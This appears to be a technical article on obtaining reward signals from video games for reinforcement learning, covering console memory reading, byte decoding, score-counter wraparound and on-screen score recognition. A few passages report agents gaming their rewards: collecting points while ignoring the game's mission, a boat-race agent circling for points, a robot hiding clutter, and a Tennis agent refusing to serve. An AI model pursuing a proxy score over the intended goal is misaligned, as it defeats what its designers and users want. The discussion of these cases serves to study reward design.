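# Deriving reward signals from game state and on-screen scores in agent training

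## What a reward signal is and why most games do not supply one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. The agent tries actions without being shown which are right and receives numbers in return. A training algorithm then makes actions that led to high totals more likely. Video games have been used to train such agents for well over a decade because they are cheap to run, can restart without harm and often keep a score already. But that score is meant for a human player, and most games have no way to pass it to a learning program. Many games keep no score at all. Anyone training an agent on a game must therefore first get a number out of it and then decide how to turn that number into a reward.

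### The learning loop

In Snake, the player uses four arrow keys to steer a snake that advances one cell of a grid at each step. Each apple adds one point and one segment of length, and the game ends when the head hits a wall or the body. To train an agent to play, a developer wraps the game as an environment, a program that sends the agent observations, accepts its actions and scores them. At each step, the agent receives a picture of the grid as its observation, and its policy (the part that chooses actions from observations) picks a key. The environment then moves the snake and sends back a new picture and a reward, such as 1 if the snake has just eaten and 0 otherwise. An episode is one attempt at the game, which lasts until the snake crashes or a time limit runs out.

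What the agent has to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with later rewards counting for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the return from step *t* of an episode that ends at step *T* as

$$G_t = \sum_{i=0}^{T-t-1} \gamma^{i}\, r_{t+i}$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for the action at step *t* and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The next reward counts in full, the one after it counts $\gamma$ times its value, the third $\gamma^2$ times, and so on to the end of the episode. Suppose the snake eats on its fifth move and again on its tenth, then crashes on its twelfth. Counting moves from zero, $r_4$ and $r_9$ are 1 and every other reward is 0. With $\gamma = 1$ the return from the start is 2. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it is $0.9^4 + 0.9^9$, or about 1.04. A detour that delayed the first apple by two moves would bring in $0.9^6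 \approx 0.53$ for it instead of 0.66, so discounting favours the shorter path. The crash itself costs nothing in this scheme. Its price is the apples that the snake would have gone on to eat, and the training algorithm can pick that up only by comparing short episodes with longer ones.

Discounting also keeps the return finite in games that might never end. As a rule of thumb, Murphy takes a factor of $1 - 1/T$ to mean that the agent plans over roughly *T* steps; if a step lasts a tenth of a second, $\gamma = 0.95$ corresponds to two seconds. The Atari agents that Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) tested in *The Arcade Learning Environment* acted twelve times per second. At that pace, $\gamma = 0.99$ gives a horizon of about eight seconds, and a bonus two minutes away, or 1,440 steps, shrinks to around half a millionth of its original value. A game that awards points only at the end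 of a long level can therefore keep score correctly and still give such an agent almost nothing to learn from. OpenAI encountered this problem with *Gym Retro* (2018), a platform of more than 1,000 console games. Algorithms of the time did very well on games like Gradius, a shooter that awards points for each enemy hit, but struggled where rewards were rare or where play required planning more than a few seconds ahead.

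### Goal, score, state and reward

Four things in this picture are easy to run together, and Snake hides the differences because in Snake they nearly coincide.

The goal is what the game's designer wants the player to do, such as grow as long as possible, rescue the princess or finish the race. The program may have no variable that corresponds to it. The score is the number that the game keeps for its player, usually shown in a corner of the screen. The game state is all the data the program holds in order to run, such as the cells of the snake's body, its heading, the position of the apple and the score. The reward is the number that the training algorithm maximises. The environment's developer writes the rule that computes it. That rule may use the increase in score since the last step, as above, or it may ignore the score and use another part of the state, such as whether the snake has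 moved closer to the apple.

The agent's observation usually reveals only part of the state. In Murphy's example, an agent in a maze sees only the view straight ahead, so the same picture of a door could come from many different places. Even in Snake, a single frame may not show which way the snake is heading.

A game's score can diverge from its goal even when nobody has made a mistake. A designer can use a score that doesn't closely track the goal because human players have other reasons to continue, such as curiosity about the next level or boredom with the current one, which a training algorithm lacks. OpenAI, which used the increase in score as the reward in Gym Retro, reported numerous games in which agents kept collecting points and neglected what it called the "implicit mission". In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues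 (2026) trace many such cases to a tension between what designers want and the objective they write down. Their example is a household robot that earns reward for reducing visible clutter and may therefore push things under the table.

The theoretical question behind this is whether one number can express a goal at all. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that everything we mean by goals amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single received signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2022) works out which requirements a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without confirming or refuting it outright. Somebody wrapping a game meets a more modest, practical problem much sooner, because even if some reward would express the designer's goal exactly, the score may not be that reward.

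### Games that only draw pixels

An environment written for learning supplies the reward itself. A standard example is CartPole, the first exercise in Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* (Gymnasium is a Python library that gives many environments a common interface). The agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. Its program passes each action to a function named `step`, which returns the new observation, the reward, one flag for a genuine ending, another for a time limit, and debugging information. The reward is 1 for every step on which the pole stays up. An episode lasts at most 500 steps, so the highest possible undiscounted return is 500. CartPole's task and reward were designed together, so the return measures how long the agent keeps the pole balanced.

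A commercial or hobby game has no `step` function. Its main loop reads the keys, updates the variables and draws a frame, often sixty times per second, without waiting for the agent to compute its next move. The game outputs only pictures and sound. If it keeps a score, the score is in a variable whose name and location only the programmer knew.

A signal that an episode has ended can be as hard to obtain as the reward. Bellemare and colleagues had to cap the number of frames in a few Atari games; in Tennis, an agent could otherwise prolong the match forever by refusing to serve. In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision-language model (a model that takes images and text as input and produces text) on browser games. They found no end-of-game signal that was reliable across their collection, so they stopped each episode after a fixed budget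 of at most 960 ticks, each lasting a fifth of a second.

Qiu and colleagues had a coding agent study the source code of 2,522 entries in js13kGames, a competition for very small browser games. The agent found no score in 923 of them, or 37 per cent, and judged the score eligible as a training signal in 853, about a third. A stricter filter, which also removed games that would not run in isolation, left 395. Usable rewards were also in the minority among the Flash games that OpenAI had packaged ten years earlier for *Universe* (2016), its platform for operating ordinary programs through the screen. Of the 1,000 in the first release, 100 had a reward function. Neither collection is a random sample of games, and the Flash figure depends partly on how much work OpenAI had done by the release date. Usable rewards may be even rarer in big commercial games. Justesen, Bontrager and colleagues (2017)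 note in their survey *Deep Learning for Video Game Playing* that open-world games do not always have a clear reward.

### Three kinds of access

Getting rewards out of a video game takes work. Schmid and Frosio (2026), two NVIDIA researchers, open *Training a Conditioned Video Game Agent on a VLM Annotated Dataset* by saying that it requires access to the game's engine. That is slightly too strong, because a developer can also read the score off the screen as a player does, and Schmid and Frosio themselves propose having a vision-language model label recorded play. A score reader, which is code that obtains the score while the game runs, can use the game's memory, its screen or its source code.

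Memory access suits old console games, which run inside an emulator, a program that imitates the original machine and exposes its memory. Once the developer knows which bytes hold the score, reading them is fast and exact. Finding them takes more work and has to be repeated for each game. According to the *Gym Retro* repository, each of its roughly 1,000 integrations has files that list memory locations, reward functions, end conditions and saved starting states. The search also gets harder as memory grows. An Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of working memory, while the Sega Genesis, according to OpenAI's *Retro Contest* announcement (2018), has more than 500 times as much. OpenAI had given up on reading memory entirely for Flash games because each game stored the relevant values in its own way.

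Reading the screen requires no knowledge of the program's internals, so in principle it works for anything with a visible number. But it can be unreliable, and a misread digit makes the reward itself wrong. OpenAI found that off-the-shelf text recognition did well on standard fonts against clean backgrounds but struggled with the ornate lettering, moving scenery and flashing effects of real games, so it built its own recognition network. In April 2018, sixteen months after releasing Universe, it named screen-based detection of game state as one reason the Universe environments had often been unreliable.

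With the source code, a developer can add a line that exposes the score variable directly. Qiu and colleagues inserted exactly one line into each of their 395 games and left the game logic untouched. The reading is then as exact as one from memory, and a coding agent can do most of the searching. But the agent has to interpret somebody else's program, and it may choose the wrong variable or misunderstand when the variable changes, so an exact reading can still measure the wrong thing. *Game2Player* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the error rate for a more ambitious job, in which a coding agent adapts existing web games and writes whole tasks with their own measures of progress and success. In a controlled rebuild of 20 games, 65 per cent of the tasks were correctly implemented at first, and 72 per cent after other agents had played them and reported faults.

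How a developer accesses the game also determines what else a reward can use. With access to memory or source code, the reward can use any part of the game state, including health, position and level, even if the game doesn't display it. A reward derived from the screen can use only what the game draws.

### What the host reads and the policy does not

Training usually keeps two programs apart so that using numbers from inside the game to compute rewards does not give the policy an unfair advantage. The host runs the game, calls the score reader and computes the reward, while the policy receives observations and returns actions. In Universe, pixels and rewards travelled over different network connections. Qiu and colleagues give their policy the recent frames, a record of its own actions, the actions still waiting in the queue and some timing information. The source code, the coding agent's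 analysis and the score reader stay with the host. If the game draws its score on the screen, the policy still sees it, as any other player would.

The host may have this privilege because the reward is used only during training, where it determines how the training algorithm changes the policy. The trained policy plays without it. A policy that took memory values as input would still need them after training, and could not play a game for which nobody had built a reader. Giving the player those values could also change what the game tests. Jiang and colleagues separate what the scoring code and the player can read by defining two views of the hidden state. One is a small set of variables that only the scoring code reads. The other, for players that are programs, contains what a person could see or infer from the screen, so it may include the positions of visible objects but never the value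 of a face-down card.

Withholding the game state from a policy hurts its performance less than one might expect, at least when the screen shows what matters. Bellemare and colleagues, working with simple linear learners in 2012, gave one agent the Atari's memory as its observation and were surprised that it did not outperform the agents that received images. More recently, Qiu and colleagues compared two hand-written programs for Stack, a game of dropping blocks onto a tower, in a simulator with a three-second delay. The program that read the true state completed the tower in all 16 games. The program that worked from screenshots, with the simulator's colours and geometry built in, completed it in 14.

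### From Atari to vision-language agents

In 2012, Bellemare and colleagues wrapped an Atari emulator so that dozens of games supplied a score and an ending through one interface. According to Justesen and colleagues, this became the main environment for the first deep reinforcement learning papers to work from raw pixels. OpenAI then tried to convert games in bulk, hoping that agents with broad experience would no longer have to learn each new task from scratch. Universe, released in 2016, worked through the screen, while Gym Retro, released in 2018, returned to using emulators and reading game memory. OpenAI archived the Gym Retro repository in May 2026. The problem returned in 2025 and 2026 with agents built on vision-language models, which can read an unfamiliar screen but need practice in many varied environments to learn how each game responds. Recent collections include GameWorld,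 a benchmark of 34 browser games; Jiang and colleagues' collection of 568 games; and PlaySuite, which has 5,734 games and uses a model to judge the play instead of code that reads the internal state. Jiang and colleagues write that the engineering required for each new game is still what limits the coverage of interactive environments generally.

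## Reading the score from console memory

An emulator stores the console's working memory as an array on the host computer, and a connected program can read any part of it while the game runs. To write a score reader, a developer has to find out which bytes hold the score and how the game encodes it.

### How the Arcade Learning Environment keeps score

Bellemare and colleagues built the Arcade Learning Environment on Stella, an Atari 2600 emulator, and added a small amount of code for each game. Docs.rs' *ale-sys 0.1.2*, a package that connects the environment to the Rust programming language, includes this code. The function `readRam` takes a position in the Atari's memory and returns the byte stored there. Other functions combine one, two or three of these bytes into a decimal score.

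Each game has its own source file, which implements the same few functions. The main one, `step`, processes the latest state of the emulator. For a typical game, it reads the current score, subtracts the previous score and stores the result as the reward. If the score was 230 and is now 240, the reward is 10. This subtraction is called differencing. `getReward` then returns the reward, and `isTerminal` returns whether the game is over.

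Differencing requires the game's code to store the previous score and keep it in sync with the game. If the stored score carried over from one episode to the next, the first reward of the new episode would be minus the final score of the old one. Restoring a saved position would cause the same problem. The interface therefore includes a reset function and functions that save and load the game code's own records.

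Once an episode ends, the emulator does nothing until the program resets the environment. *Environment Specifications*, published by the Farama Foundation, the non-profit that now maintains the project, distinguishes this reset from the console's own reset switch, which most interfaces ignore. Since version 0.5.0, the environment can also report how many lives remain. The foundation strongly encourages researchers not to end an episode when the agent loses a life, and asks those who do to say so clearly. Ending the episode there changes the problem the agent faces, because the return no longer includes points it could have earned with its remaining lives.

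### Searching for an address

The usual way to find the score's address is to play the game and watch which bytes change with the score. Suppose the screen shows 1,250 points. The developer searches the memory for every address that holds 1,250, shoots an enemy worth ten points and keeps only the addresses that now hold 1,260. After a few more rounds, usually only one or a handful remain. OpenAI released a tool for this along with Gym Retro. The tool also let developers save starting positions and design rewards.

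The search narrows quickly even in larger memories. The Nintendo Entertainment System has 2 KiB of working memory, according to Data Crystal's *Nintendo Entertainment System*, or sixteen times as much as the Atari. If its 2,048 bytes were random, a search for a particular one-byte value would leave about eight candidates, and a second search would probably leave only the right one. But much of real memory holds zeros and small counters, so a developer who starts searching when the score is zero will get a long list of useless matches.

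A search can also fail because the game doesn't store the number it displays. OpenAI's *Game Integration*, a guide for people adding games to Gym Retro, warns that a game showing 2,400 may store only 24 and draw the last two zeros as decoration. The developer must then search for 24 and multiply the result by 100. A few scores start at −1. Some games keep each digit at a separate address, and some represent health as a row of symbols, so a full bar is 9999999 and a bar missing two units is 99999. The guide recommends checking the addresses next to any that nearly fit, because games often store related variables together.

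Sometimes several addresses survive every round because the game keeps copies of the score. To tell them apart, the developer writes a new value to one of them and continues playing. If the displayed score continues from the new value, that address holds the original. If it doesn't, the address probably holds a copy, most often the high score. Code that reads the high score by mistake could pass a short test, because every point in a first game sets a new record. In later episodes, the reward would stay at zero until the agent beat its previous best.

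### The files behind Airstriker

The Arcade Learning Environment needs new code for every game. Gym Retro instead stores what the developer has found in the game's memory in text files, which one general program reads. OpenAI's guide uses Airstriker, a Sega Genesis shooter, as its example. `data.json` gives the location and format of three variables, and `scenario.json` specifies what to do with them.

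| Variable | Address | Type | Role in `scenario.json` |
|---|---|---|---|
| score | 16712270 | `>u4` | its change, multiplied by 1.0, is the reward |
| lives | 16712282 | `>u2` | must be 0 for the episode to end |
| gameover | 16712294 | `>u2` | must be 1 for the episode to end |

The three addresses are twelve bytes apart, so anyone who had found one would have found the others nearby. In the type `>u4`, `>` means the most significant byte comes first, `u` means the number is never negative, and `4` is its length in bytes.

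Gym Retro bases the reward on changes in the variables listed in the reward section, unless the file specifies otherwise. When Airstriker's score rises from 1,250 to 1,260, the reward is 10. A file can assign one coefficient to increases and another to decreases, combine several variables, and add or subtract a fixed amount at every step. To check whether the episode has ended, Gym Retro uses the variables' current values instead of changes. By default, any one condition is enough to end the episode, but Airstriker's file lists two conditions and requires both.

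Other files hold a saved starting position and a hash that identifies the game file. In its guide, OpenAI tells developers to save the position at the first playable moment, after choosing the level and difficulty in the menus. Each episode then begins in the same place with the same settings, and the agent never has to operate the menus.

These files can multiply, compare and add, which is enough for Airstriker. For games that need more, a developer can attach a script in Lua, a small programming language. The integration for 1942 on the Nintendo uses one because the game spreads each score update over several frames. A script can also correct a score that starts at −1.

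### Decoding the bytes

A program that reads the right address still gets the wrong score if it misinterprets the bytes. Programmers usually write bytes in hexadecimal, a base-16 notation with the digits 0 to 9 and A to F, so two digits can represent all 256 values of a byte.

Suppose a game stores a score as the four bytes 00 00 04 E2. Read in big-endian order, with the most significant byte first, they give 4 × 256 + 226, or 1,250. Read in little-endian order, with the least significant byte first, they give 3,791,912,960. Anyone who sees that number will notice the error, but a training program will accept it. Ten more points would raise the misread score by about 168 million. When the true score goes from 1,270 to 1,280, the last two bytes change from 04 F6 to 05 00, and the misread score falls by more than four billion, so the agent would receive an enormous penalty for scoring.

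The correct byte order may depend on the emulator as well as the console. OpenAI's guide gives the example of Genesis Plus GX, which Gym Retro uses for Sega's machines. This emulator stores two-byte numbers in the host computer's own order but splits four-byte numbers into two halves, with the more significant half first. Gym Retro has a "middle-endian" type for such cases.

A subtler error comes from misreading binary-coded decimal, in which each half of a byte holds one decimal digit, so the hexadecimal bytes 12 50 mean 1,250. The Arcade Learning Environment decodes them by splitting each byte into its two digits and adding 1 × 1,000, 2 × 100, 5 × 10 and 0. Code that reads the same bytes as a plain binary number gets 4,688.

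This mistake can go unnoticed in a casual test because the misread score still rises whenever the true one does, though unevenly. Going from 1,250 to 1,260 adds 16 to the reading, going from 1,290 to 1,300 adds 112, and going from 1,990 to 2,000 adds 1,648. The agent would get about a hundred times as much reward for ten points that take the score into a new thousand as for most other ten-point gains. OpenAI's guide suggests watching for such uneven steps. In its example, a byte falls from 144 to 137 when read as binary and from 90 to 89 when read as decimal, so decimal is probably right.

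Set Side B's *Score Keeping on the NES* explains that the 6502, on which the Nintendo's processor is based, had no hardware for multiplying arbitrary numbers. Converting a binary score into digits for the screen would have taken extra code and time, so many games stored each digit separately, in the form needed to draw it, and carried to the next digit whenever one passed 9.

Differencing can produce the wrong reward when a game stores each digit separately. When a score goes from 1,290 to 1,300, the tens digit drops from 9 to 0 and the hundreds digit rises from 2 to 3. The two changes are worth −90 and +100, which add up to the correct reward of 10. But if the developer has set coefficients only for increases, Gym Retro ignores the drop and the agent gets 100. The guide therefore tells developers to set penalties for individual digits too.

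A game may also update its digits on different frames. If the score rises from 1,290 to 1,300 and the tens digit changes first, memory briefly holds 1,200, and the agent gets −90 followed by +100. For The Guardian Legend, OpenAI rewarded only increases in the highest score seen so far. With that rule, the agent gets 0 followed by +10. This works only if the lower digit changes first. If the hundreds digit changes first, memory briefly holds 1,390, and the agent gets +100 and then nothing until the real score passes 1,390.

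Points can also arrive late. TASVideos' *RAM addresses*, a memory map for the Nintendo game Arkanoid, describes a routine that moves pending points into the score in steps of 10 or 100. An award of 150 points takes six runs of the routine, five that add 10 points each and a last one that adds 100. A reward computed from differences in the score has the right total but is spread over several moments after the action that earned it. If the episode ends before the routine has finished, the agent doesn't receive the remaining points.

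The number of bytes can be wrong as well. If a reader uses too few, it misses all progress above a certain score. If it uses too many, it includes memory that belongs to something else, and the error may not appear until much later. For example, a two-byte decimal score of 12 50 may have two empty bytes in front of it. Read as four bytes, 00 00 12 50 is still 1,250. If a later level writes 07 into the neighbouring byte, the reading jumps to 71,250.

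OpenAI's guide describes a way to test this without reaching the later level. The developer sets the score to 9,999, the largest value that two decimal bytes can hold, and earns another point. If the game and the memory viewer both show 10,000, the longer type is correct. If either shows 0 or stays at 9,999, the score probably has only two bytes, or the address is wrong. When two lengths seem possible, the guide recommends the shorter one.

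### Counters that wrap to zero

A score stored in a fixed number of digits has a maximum value. Computer Archeology's *Asteroids RAM Usage*, a memory map of the arcade version of Asteroids, lists high scores of two decimal bytes each. One byte counts tens and the other counts thousands, so the largest score they can hold is 99,990. A running score in this format has to restart from zero when the player earns ten points past that maximum.

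When the score counter passes its maximum and wraps around, subtracting the previous score from the current one produces a large negative reward. If a player with 99,950 points destroys something worth 100, a five-digit counter shows 50, and the difference is −99,900. Adding the counter's full range, here 100,000, gives the true reward of 100.

The reader also has to recognise when to make the correction. Adding 100,000 to every negative difference works only in a game whose score never falls for any other reason. If the game set the score from 12,340 back to 0 for a new round, that rule would pay out a reward of 87,660. A safer rule for a counter with range $M$ is

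$$r_t = \begin{cases} s_t - s_{t-1} + M & \text{if } s_t - s_{t-1} < -M/2 \\ s_t - s_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $s_t$ is the score at step *t*. It treats only a drop of more than half the range as a wrap. It still fails if a single award can reach half the range, or if the game resets a score that is already above that point. Rewarding only new highest scores, the remedy for digits that change at different times, would be disastrous here. After the first wrap the agent would earn nothing until it had worked its way back to the top of the counter.

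In the Arcade Learning Environment, such a correction belongs in the game's `step` function, which already holds both scores. Published results suggest that somebody has made it for Asteroids. Without the correction, an episode's rewards add up to the last displayed score minus the first, so the return cannot exceed the counter's maximum. The Papers With Code 2 leaderboard *Video Games on Atari 2600 Asteroids* lists a score of 760,005 for the agent GDI-H3. If the Atari counter has the same range as the arcade machine's, only a corrected score could be that high. This evidence is indirect because it depends on that assumption and the leaderboard lists only totals.

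Counters can wrap downwards too. Some games end when the number of lives reaches −1, which has the same bits as 255 in a single byte. If the program reading memory treats that byte as unsigned (never negative), the number of lives seems to jump from 0 to 255 when the game ends, and a test for negative lives never succeeds. According to OpenAI's guide, a jump from 0 to 255 is a strong sign that the variable needs a signed type.

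### Addresses that work only part of the time

An address that holds the score during play can hold unrelated data in a menu, because console programmers had so little memory that they often reused the same bytes for different purposes. Arkanoid has a simpler version of the problem. It keeps separate scores for its two players and uses another byte to record whose turn it is, so a program that reads only the first player's score would detect no progress during the second player's turn.

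Variables that mark the end of a game are especially prone to this. OpenAI's guide warns that a byte may switch to 1 on the game-over screen and also, briefly, between levels. The environment would then end the episode just as the agent completed a level. Since the agent would lose the points it could have earned afterwards, training could teach it to avoid the exit. The guide recommends a rule that is slightly wrong but reliable, such as ending every episode when one life is left because the last life is hard to detect. The agent then loses some play in each episode but isn't punished for making progress.

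Testing therefore has to cover more than the opening minute. OpenAI recommends playing through several levels in a row while comparing the total reward with the score on the screen. It also recommends trying unusual endings, such as running out of time. If the game offers to continue after a death, the episode has to end before the agent can accept. Gym Retro's tool can record a session as a starting position and a list of button presses, so a developer can replay the same levels after each change to the code that reads the score.

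### From Gym Retro to Stable Retro

Text files and a search tool made it practical to add games in large numbers. With the full release in May 2018, OpenAI's public collection grew from about 100 games, roughly 70 for the Atari and 30 for Sega consoles, to more than 1,000. OpenAI said some of the integrations were in beta and asked users to report bugs, so some of the rewards may not have been tested over several levels.

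The collection includes only a few non-commercial games for testing, so users have to obtain the other game files themselves. Gym Retro compares each file's fingerprint, a SHA-1 hash, with the one in the integration. This check also matters for the score, because another release of the same game may store its variables elsewhere in memory. OpenAI preferred American releases where it had a choice.

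OpenAI archived the Gym Retro repository on 29 May 2026, so nobody can correct a wrong address there. Gym Retro lists support for Python versions only up to 3.8. Development continues in Stable Retro, and Farama Foundation's *Game Integration* describes the same file formats for use with Gymnasium, including the same type codes and default settings. A developer should be able to reuse an old `data.json` with little or no change. The Arcade Learning Environment also remains in use. Hugging Face's *Atari Environment* makes more than 100 of its games available through OpenEnv, a newer framework for training environments.

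## Reading the score from the screen

Developers often lack the access needed to read a score from a game's memory or source code. The game may run on a physical console or a remote server, or it may be a commercial program with no published source code or memory map. The developer then has only the screen image, and needs software that can recognise the score in it.

### From a picture to a number

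The hobbyist jkjung-avt did this for Galaga, a shooter on the Nintendo Famicom Mini. The first step was to save a few frames, open them in an image editor and note exactly where each digit of the score appears. The same frames supplied a small picture of each digit from 0 to 9. On every new frame, the program crops the rectangle at each digit's position and compares it with the ten stored pictures. For a cropped rectangle $x$ and the stored picture $p_k$ of digit $k$, it computes the distance

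$$d_k = \sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - p_{k,i})^2}$$

where $i$ runs over the pixels, and picks the digit with the smallest distance. It then joins the digits into a number such as 20,380. The program also looks for the word "RESULT", which appears when the game is over.

Galaga suits this method, which is partly why jkjung-avt chose it. Every digit has a fixed place, so cropping also separates the digits. If a game centres its score or draws a narrow 1, the code must first find the gaps between digits. Moving scenery behind the score changes the pixels and therefore the distances. The Galaga code returns the nearest digit however large the distance is, so an explosion drawn over the score would still produce a number. A limit on the distance would let the program return "no reading" instead.

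General-purpose text recognition needs no stored pictures, but it can be slow. *OCR in Qwoppy*, a hobbyist's account of training an agent on the running game QWOP, reports about one step per second with Tesseract, a free recognition program, probably because the Python connection to Tesseract saved every picture to disk first. The hobbyist replaced Tesseract with a small neural network, trained on images made by combining digits cut from screenshots. The network read 97 per cent of the test data correctly when it scanned each image from top to bottom, and 87 per cent when it scanned from left to right.

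Published error rates for reading game scores are scarce, and the 97 per cent accuracy figure is hard to apply to live play because the test images were also clean and generated. If the figure refers to whole scores, a program that reads sixty frames per second makes almost two mistakes every second. If it refers to single digits, the program reads a four-digit score correctly only about 89 per cent of the time. Even 99.9 per cent accuracy on whole scores would mean a mistake about every 17 seconds at sixty frames per second, or about every three minutes at five readings per second.

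The program therefore has to reject implausible readings before it computes differences. It can check the format first. QWOP's score is a distance in metres with at most one decimal place, so a reading with two decimal points must be wrong. The program can also reject a score that falls, though not in QWOP, where the distance can be negative. Finally, it can limit how much the score may rise between readings. If no single award in a game exceeds 1,000 points, a jump from 1,250 to 7,250 is almost certainly an error, and the program keeps 1,250.

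A strict limit on how much the score can rise between readings can block valid rewards. Suppose the limit is 1,000 points and the game awards an unexpected bonus of 5,000. The program rejects the new score and keeps the old one. Every later reading is also more than 1,000 points above the old score, so the program rejects those too, and the reward stays at zero for the rest of the episode. A better rule accepts small rises at once and large ones after several consistent readings. This rule still fails if the recogniser always misreads a particular 1 as a 7, because the wrong readings are also consistent.

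### OpenAI's Universe

OpenAI released Universe in December 2016 and tried to use it to make screen reading work for large numbers of games. In *Issue 19* of his newsletter Import AI, OpenAI's Clark (2016) took the time spent on Universe as a sign that environments and computation were becoming strategically more important than static datasets.

Each environment was a Docker container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. The agent operated the program through VNC, a standard for controlling another computer's desktop. It received pictures of the screen and sent key presses and mouse movements. For a Flash game, a control program inside the container opened the game in Chrome and clicked through the menus.

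The same control program produced the reward. It connected to its own container's screen, located the score and passed the picture to OpenAI's recognition network, a convolutional neural network. It then sent the result to the agent's side. Packt's *Deep Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* describes this part of Universe as a small "rewarder" that runs in the background.

The release contained more than 1,000 environments, and OpenAI said "a few hundred" of them had rewards. Only some of those rewards came from reading the screen. The Atari games used scores from the emulator's memory, and the collection also included 80 small browser tasks, such as clicking a particular button. OpenAI had sifted through more than 30,000 Flash games, but it probably used its screen reader only for the hundred or so that came with rewards.

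In early results, an agent learned Pong in an hour and reached a score of +17, out of a maximum of +21. People playing the same version, which ran at four times normal speed, scored −11. Pong was one of the Atari games, so this result showed that an agent could learn over a remote desktop but did not test the score reader. Better evidence for it comes from several Flash racing games, on which OpenAI reported success after rescaling the rewards. A boat race in Universe later became a well-known example of an agent collecting points instead of finishing the course.

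In April 2018 OpenAI reported that it had not got good results from Universe. It blamed the unreliable screen reading and the fact that the environments ran asynchronously and only in real time.

In asynchronous play, the game doesn't wait for the agent. If an agent playing Snake takes longer than usual to choose an action, the snake moves farther before the action takes effect, so the same action has a different result. OpenAI warned users that an agent in Universe could not take "thinking breaks".

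Real-time play limits how much experience an agent can collect. In its later Retro Contest, OpenAI equated a million time steps with about 18 hours of play. At that pace, ten million steps take about seven and a half days in a single environment, whereas an emulator can run as fast as the computer allows. Running copies of the game in parallel helps, but each copy needs its own browser and screen. OpenAI's agent for the online game slither.io generally controlled 32 copies at once.

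OpenAI did not publish how much each problem contributed. Gym Retro removed all three at once, so its success can't show how well Universe would have worked with a perfect score reader.

### What one wrong digit does

Suppose the score stays at 1,250, but the program reads it as 7,250 for a single frame. Subtracting each reading from the next gives a reward of +6,000 on that frame and −6,000 on the one after. The errors cancel in an undiscounted sum over the episode.

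The two errors don't cancel for every action, because the return includes only future rewards. Without discounting, they add up to zero for any action taken before the misread frame. For the action taken on the misread frame, only the loss is still to come, so that action looks 6,000 points worse than it was. With a discount factor of 0.99, earlier actions are affected too. For the action just before the misread frame, the errors add 6,000 − 0.99 × 6,000, or 60 points, to the return, as much as six real enemies at ten points each.

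A misreading does more damage if the episode ends on that frame, because no later frame corrects the error. It also does more damage if the developer discards negative changes, perhaps to ignore the drop when a game resets its score, because the agent then keeps the unearned +6,000. If misreadings are more common when the agent takes certain actions, such as causing explosions near the score, training will encourage those actions.

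Many developers clip rewards, replacing every gain with +1 and every loss with −1. *Optimistic Policy Regularization (2026)* describes training on Atari games with clipped rewards and reporting results in the original points. Clipping makes the reward from a misreading no larger than any other, but it can also stop the errors from cancelling. The table compares the total reward when the true score stays at 1,250 with the total when it rises to 1,260 just after the misread frame.

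| Rule | Readings 1,250, 7,250, 1,250 | Readings 1,250, 7,250, 1,260 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain differencing | 0 (correct: 0) | +10 (correct: +10) |
| Negative changes discarded | +6,000 (correct: 0) | +6,000 (correct: +10) |
| Clipped to −1, 0 or +1 | 0 (correct: 0) | 0 (correct: +1) |
| Clipped, negative changes discarded | +1 (correct: 0) | +1 (correct: +1) |

With clipping alone, the false gain becomes +1 and the change from 7,250 to 1,260 becomes −1, so they cancel and the ten real points are lost. If the developer also discards losses, every misreading can look like a successful shot. One false +1 matters little, but a reader that flickers between two values several times a second could give more reward than the game does. Rejecting the bad reading before calculating the score difference is safer, because the rewards in the second case are then 0 and +10, the same as they would be without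 the one-frame error.

### Points that appear late or not at all

A correct reading can arrive too late to line up with the action that earned the points. In Universe, OpenAI measured an average reaction time of about 150 milliseconds over the public internet, or nine frames at 60 frames per second. The picture took 110 milliseconds to arrive, the agent took 10 to compute an action, and the action took 30 to take effect. The delay fell to 80 milliseconds on a local network and 40 on a single machine. Rewards travelled separately from the pictures, and Universe queued them until the agent's next step, so a reward could reach the agent alongside a picture from a different moment.

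Short delays don't ruin training. At a discount factor of 0.99 per frame, a nine-frame delay reduces the discounted value of a reward by only about 9 per cent, though it makes it harder for the agent to tell which of several quick actions earned the points.

The game's own animation can add a longer delay. A counter that climbs gradually to its new total, as in Arkanoid, spreads one award over many frames. If the digits roll like an odometer's, the recogniser also has to interpret frames that show the bottom of one digit and the top of the next. Waiting until the number has stayed the same for several frames avoids these partial digits, and the agent then receives the whole award at once, after the animation has finished.

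A banner or pause menu may cover the score. The score reader should keep the last good value and give no reward until the number reappears. If the score was 1,250 before the banner and is 1,400 afterwards, subtracting the two gives a reward of 150, although it doesn't show when the agent earned those points. A reader that treats a hidden score as zero would give rewards of −1,250 and then +1,400.

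Some games show a score only on a results screen. The host has to keep the game running after the agent loses, block any key press that would dismiss the screen, and read the number before resetting the environment. The host can add the whole score to the reward for the agent's last action. But if a time limit ends the episode first, the results screen never appears, and even a good attempt gets no reward.

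### Matching a whole screen

Many games show no useful number but always display the same picture at an important moment. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) uses such pictures to track how far vision-language models get in 1990s games. Its checkpoint images come from recorded walkthroughs, in which a person plays the game to the end. When the model's screen matches one of them, the program records that checkpoint.

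The program compares perceptual hashes of the images because an exact comparison would fail if a single pixel differed. A perceptual hash is a short string of bits designed to stay similar when two pictures look similar. (The SHA-1 hash that Gym Retro uses to identify game files changes completely after any alteration.) The program then calculates the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions at which two hashes differ. For example, 10110010 and 10100011 have a distance of 2. By default, two screens match if the distance is below 12.

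The right threshold depends on the game. For Kirby's Dream Land, Zhang and colleagues use values between 6 and 8. A health bar or a recording at another resolution can make a screen differ from the walkthrough even when the player has reached the same place. A looser threshold tolerates these differences but is more likely to match the wrong scene. The method also works less well when the important change is small. In The Incredible Machine, a tiny textbook marks the end of a level while the rest of the screen hardly changes. Zhang and colleagues plan to compare only a cropped part of the screen in such cases.

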